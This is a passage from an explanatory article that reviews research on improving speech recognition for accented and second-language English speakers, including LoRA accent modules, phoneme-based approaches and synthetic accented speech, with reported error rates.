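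Sun and colleagues tried two changes to training. The first made the network also predict the speaker's level, which counted for a tenth of the training penalty. The second hid short stretches of time and bands of frequency in the A2 recordings, so that the network could not rely on any single detail. The first change brought the average WER to 8.1%, the second to 7.4%, and both together to 7.2%. Inserted words in A2 speech fell from 7.7% after plain fine-tuning to about 2%.

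The hidden stretches must have helped other learners too. A2 speakers supplied only 2.7% of the words in the collection, so removing all their errors would have lowered the average error rate by about half a point, but it fell by 1.8 points. The researchers did not try hiding parts of everyone's recordings, which might have worked as well or better. They also did not test native speakers, so nobody knows whether the change made recognition worse for them.

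Substitutions made up only 46% of Whisper's original errors on this speech, so much of the gain came from handling hesitation better, which has little to do with unfamiliar accents or missing sound categories.

### A small module for each accent

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. If W₀ is one of the network's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

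W = W₀ + αBA

where A and B are narrow matrices and α sets the strength of the correction. For a matrix of 768 rows and 768 columns, W₀ has 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, so together they have 24,576, or about 4% as many. A developer can therefore train one correction per accent and store them all beside a single recogniser.

In *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025) did this for the six first languages in L2-ARCTIC. They trained each module on three speakers with the same first language and tested on the fourth speaker, using sentences that were not in the training data. The modules adapted Whisper's encoder, and a shared module adapted its decoder. The table gives the results when the recogniser is not given the speaker's accent.

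| What they trained | WER, L2-ARCTIC | WER, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.77% | 5.78% |
| The whole network | 12.21% | 7.90% |
| One module for all accents | 12.32% | 6.32% |
| Six accent modules | 11.77% | 5.81% |

Training the whole network cut learners' error rate by 1.6 points but raised the error rate for LibriSpeech's mostly native readers by 2.1 points. The accent modules reduced learners' errors further, with almost no loss of accuracy on native speech.

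Bagat and colleagues averaged all six accent modules so that they would not have to identify the accent. When they did know the accent, using only the matching module did worse than the plain average. The best mixture gave the matching module half the weight and each of the other five a tenth. With only three speakers per accent, a module probably learns those speakers' individual habits along with the accent, and mixing in the other modules reduces the effect of those habits.

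The researchers also left one accent out of training. The modules still reduced errors on that accent, except for Hindi speakers, whereas training the whole network worsened recognition of new accents. Training on learners from one country can therefore improve recognition of learners from another. The experiment with Irish and Canadian readers could not show this.

Other researchers have trained separate parts of the recogniser for different accents. Husain and colleagues trained one module for each of their three regions and a fourth for all other speakers, which still requires knowing where a speaker comes from. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition*, trained a router, a small network that processes the whole recording and selects two of five sub-networks. Training first used accent labels to steer each accent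 towards its own sub-network, then dropped the labels, so the finished system doesn't need them.

Lee and colleagues trained on speech from Australian, Canadian, English, Scottish and American volunteers in Common Voice and tested on nine other accents, including Indian, Malaysian and Welsh. In the largest version, the WER fell from 17.3% to 12.5% on the new accents and from 7.7% to 5.9% for Americans. The gap between new and familiar accents shrank from 10.4 points to 7.0. With sub-networks trained without accent labels, the WER on the new accents was 15.4%, so about two-fifths of the improvement did not depend on the labels.

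In *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models*, Dahal, Guragain and colleagues (2026) assign modules to types of sound rather than to accents. One module handles vowels, another handles stops such as "p" and "d", and four more divide up the other consonants. Because every accent contains these types, the recogniser never has to identify the accent. When each L2-ARCTIC accent was left out of training in turn, the average WER on the missing accent was 9.98%, compared with 11.38% for a single shared module, and WER was lower for all six accents.

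It is less clear that the types of sound produced the gain. The program that guides the choice of module put only 36% of L2-ARCTIC's frames in the right category, and Dahal and colleagues did not try six modules without this guidance. The unadapted recogniser also had a WER of 17.93% in this test but 30.82% in their main one, although both used L2-ARCTIC. All L2-ARCTIC speakers read the same text, and the researchers mention keeping training and test sentences apart only for the main test. They report no results for native speech.

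### Listeners who share a first language

Learners of English often say they find it easier to follow someone who shares their first language, which researchers call the interlanguage speech intelligibility benefit. *The Interlanguage Speech Intelligibility Benefit as Bias Toward Native-Language Phonology* (Wang and van Heuven, 2015) tested for this benefit in pooled data from three studies and found none in absolute terms. Native listeners scored 93% on native speakers, about 30 points more than any pairing that involved a learner. Learners who shared a first language did no better than the other learner pairings.

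The benefit appears after allowing for how intelligible the speakers are to everyone and how well the listeners understand everyone:

benefit = observed score − (overall mean + speaker effect + listener effect)

Sharing a first language helps learners understand each other's English, but not enough to make up for a weaker command of English. In one of the experiments, Chinese listeners identified only 30% of Chinese speakers' English vowels, the lowest score of any pairing. But Chinese speakers scored 10 points below the overall mean of 49%, and Chinese listeners 16 points below, so the expected score was about 22% (the published means are rounded). The benefit of a shared language was therefore 8 points. Over all three studies, the benefit averaged 6.8 points for learners with the same first language and −2.4 for learners with different ones.

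Recognisers can gain in a similar way. *Discrete Tokens Exhibit Interlanguage Speech Intelligibility Benefit* found that sound clusters formed from a speaker's first language worked best. When a Japanese learner said "appreciated", for example, the recogniser wrote "appliciated" with English clusters but got the word right with Japanese ones, probably because Japanese does not separate "r" from "l". Japanese clusters cut the WER for Japanese learners from 59.9% to 55.2% but raised it for Americans from 12.3% to 14.9%. Unlike human listeners, the recogniser also gained from mismatched languages, with Chinese and Spanish clusters beating English ones for every group of learners. Part of the benefit may therefore come from using clusters that are less finely tuned to English, whatever language they come from.

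A Japanese person who understands Japanese-accented English also knows English. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced Modeling of Interlanguage Speech Intelligibility Benefit with L1-L2 Multi-Task Learning*, therefore adjusted the clusters for both languages at once. The network learned to transcribe 960 hours of native English and 661 hours of native Japanese through the same clusters, and training minimised

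total penalty = (1 − α) × English penalty + α × Japanese penalty

The next table shows the WER when training included no accented speech at all. For the last row, α was 0.3.

| Sound clusters | Americans | Japanese learners | Ten learners with the lowest pronunciation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formed from English, then fixed | 12.7% | 54.4% | 68.9% |
| Formed from Japanese, then fixed | 13.3% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
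| Formed from English, adjusted for English | 11.4% | 52.6% | 67.3% |
| Formed from Japanese, adjusted for both | 11.8% | 51.2% | 66.0% |

Training a recogniser on both Japanese and English gave the lowest error rate for Japanese learners of English, but it still got half their words wrong. Its error rate was only 1.4 points lower than that of the best recogniser adjusted for English alone, and accuracy for American speakers fell by 0.4 points.

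Onda and colleagues then used the clusters to train new recognisers on small amounts of Japanese-accented English. All three rows start from Japanese clusters.

| Sound clusters | 2 hours | 5 hours | 11.2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 43.0% | 28.8% | 8.0% |
| Adjusted for English | 39.8% | 23.8% | 11.0% |
| Adjusted for both (α = 0.3) | 34.7% | 23.2% | 9.5% |

With two or five hours of accented recordings, clusters adjusted for both languages gave a word error rate about 19% lower, in relative terms, than fixed clusters. At two hours, adding Japanese accounted for 5.1 points of the 8.3-point reduction. At five hours it accounted for only 0.6 points, and with all 11.2 hours the fixed clusters did best. Knowledge of the speaker's first language seems to substitute for accented recordings when there are hardly any.

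The 11.2-hour results may overstate the recogniser's accuracy on new sentences. The researchers used different speakers for training and testing, but these learners read from a common set of 460 sentences, and the paper does not mention using different sentences for training and testing. The recogniser may have learned the text along with the accent. The researchers did not test the adapted recognisers on native English.

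### Writing the accent into the dictionary

An earlier approach uses a linguist's knowledge of the first language. In *Incorporating L2 Phonemes Using Articulatory Features for Robust Speech Recognition*, Wang, Lee and Oh (2023) wrote rules for how Korean speakers change English sounds, such as "v" to "b", and used them to add pronunciations to the dictionary. "Thank" got six pronunciations, which combined three versions of its first consonant with two of its vowel. During training, the recogniser could match a recording to whichever pronunciation fitted best.

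Some of those sounds are not English phonemes. The researchers therefore combined 39 English phonemes with 36 Korean ones and merged 13 pairs that speakers produce in much the same way, leaving 62. The shared set also let the recogniser train on ordinary Korean speech. They tested it on the four Korean speakers in L2-ARCTIC and on four Americans reading the same sentences.

| Training speech | Phonemes | WER, Korean speakers | WER, Americans |
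|---|---|---|---|
| Native English | 39 | 10.75% | 2.59% |
| Native English and native Korean | 62 | 9.67% | 2.67% |
| First row plus 100 hours of Korean-accented English | 39 | 9.59% | 2.58% |
| First row plus 1,000 hours of Korean-accented English | 39 | 9.56% | 2.81% |
| Second row plus 100 hours of Korean-accented English | 62 | 8.72% | 2.66% |
| Second row plus 1,000 hours of Korean-accented English | 62 | 8.59% | 2.48% |

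With only the English phonemes, ten times as much accented speech improved the Korean speakers' results by just 0.03 points and made the Americans' worse. Wang, Lee and Oh suggest that when a learner pronounces "thin" as "sin" and the dictionary allows only "th", the network learns to label an "s" sound as "th", which makes the two sounds harder to tell apart in everyone's speech. With the added pronunciations, the network can label the sound as "s" and still recognise the word as "thin".

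Fine-tuning on Korean-accented speech with 62 phonemes also lowered the error rate for L2-ARCTIC's other five groups, from 16.25% before any accented training to 15.60%. Fine-tuning with the English phonemes alone raised it to 17.16%. The rules were written for Korean, but some of the substitutions also occur in other accents.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the phonemes, because the 62-phoneme recogniser was also trained on 960 hours of Korean speech. Someone also has to write the rules for each first language, which is one reason later work has tried to learn them from recordings.

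### African English recognisers on British accents

A recogniser built for one accent sometimes makes fewer errors on another accent than the recogniser built for that accent. Hollands, Blackburn and Christensen (2022), in *Evaluating the Performance of State-of-the-Art ASR Systems on Non-Native English*, tested Google's 16 English recognisers, each sold for a particular country or territory, on the Speech Accent Archive. For speakers from the United Kingdom, the British recogniser had a WER of 24%, while the Nigerian, Tanzanian and South African ones had 18%. The researchers found that the African recognisers did better mainly on northern English, Scottish and Welsh accents.

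The Ghanaian recogniser had the lowest or joint lowest error rate for 122 of the 191 first languages in the test, compared with 43 for the American one. Using it for everybody would have cut the average WER for second-language speakers from 24.62% to 19.57%. Using the best recogniser for each first language would have cut it to 17.8%. That figure is optimistic because Hollands and colleagues chose the recognisers after seeing the results, and some languages had only one to three speakers.

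They suspect that Google trained the British recogniser on too narrow a range of British speech. This fits the idea that examples were missing, but Google did not say what it trained any of the recognisers on. The five African recognisers came first or joint first for nearly the same number of languages (112 to 122), so they may have been one system under five names, perhaps newer than the British one. The country in a product's name is a poor guide to whose speech it recognises. The recogniser sold for India, for example, got 44% of words wrong for speakers from India.

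### Missing examples or missing sound categories

If a recogniser mainly needs to learn an accent's particular sound substitutions, training on the wrong ones should do little good. Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial speech in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*. They fitted a synthetic voice to an Indian or Korean speaker from L2-ARCTIC, using ten recorded sentences. A language model then rewrote the phonemes to imitate the accent, changing "will" to "vill", for example. A control version replaced the same share of phonemes at random.

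Random substitutions gave wav2vec 2.0 most of the same improvement. Even the substitutions that annotators had marked in real recordings usually beat random ones by less than one percentage point. Recognisers seem to get better at handling unusual pronunciations in general, as well as specific ones.

The synthetic voice mattered more than the phoneme changes. For the Indian speaker, the voice alone cut the WER from 25.4% to 19.6%, and adding the language model's phoneme changes lowered it only to 18.9%. The voice had picked up some of the accent from the ten sentences, and perhaps the sound of the recording room too. Training on 500 real sentences instead of 500 synthetic ones cut the WER to 12.2%. Adding synthetic sentences to real ones helped only when there were fewer than eight real sentences for the Indian accent, or fewer than about 25 for the Korean accent. Halychanskyi and colleagues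 report no results for native speakers.

Giving a recogniser a few transcribed examples at the time of use reduces accent errors much less. Roll, Graham and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, 2025) gave Phi-4 up to twelve transcribed sentences before the one it had to recognise, without changing its weights. Word error rate fell from 2.5% to 1.6% on the mostly American CMU ARCTIC but only from 6.5% to 6.2% on L2-ARCTIC, so the gap between the two grew from 4.0 to 4.6 points.

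Missing examples are the better-supported explanation for accent errors, because training on more speakers helped even when none of them had the test accent, and real accented recordings gave the largest gains. But the Korean experiment suggests that extra examples can do little good when the recogniser has to match them to the wrong sounds. In the Japanese experiment, using the speakers' first language helped less as accented recordings became more plentiful. The two results are compatible because the Korean recogniser trained on phoneme labels, which could be wrong, while the Japanese one trained on text and could learn for itself how sound relates to spelling. If this difference explains the results, end-to-end recognisers mostly need more speakers, and explicit sound categories matter mainly where an accent has very little recorded speech.

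Neither remedy can recover a distinction that the speaker does not make, so recognisers still need context. Sullivan, Shibano and Abdul-Mageed (2022), in *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English with Transfer Learning*, found that adding a separate language model still helped a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 recognise learners' speech. On clear native speech, the network may already have learned enough about word sequences to make a separate language model unnecessary.
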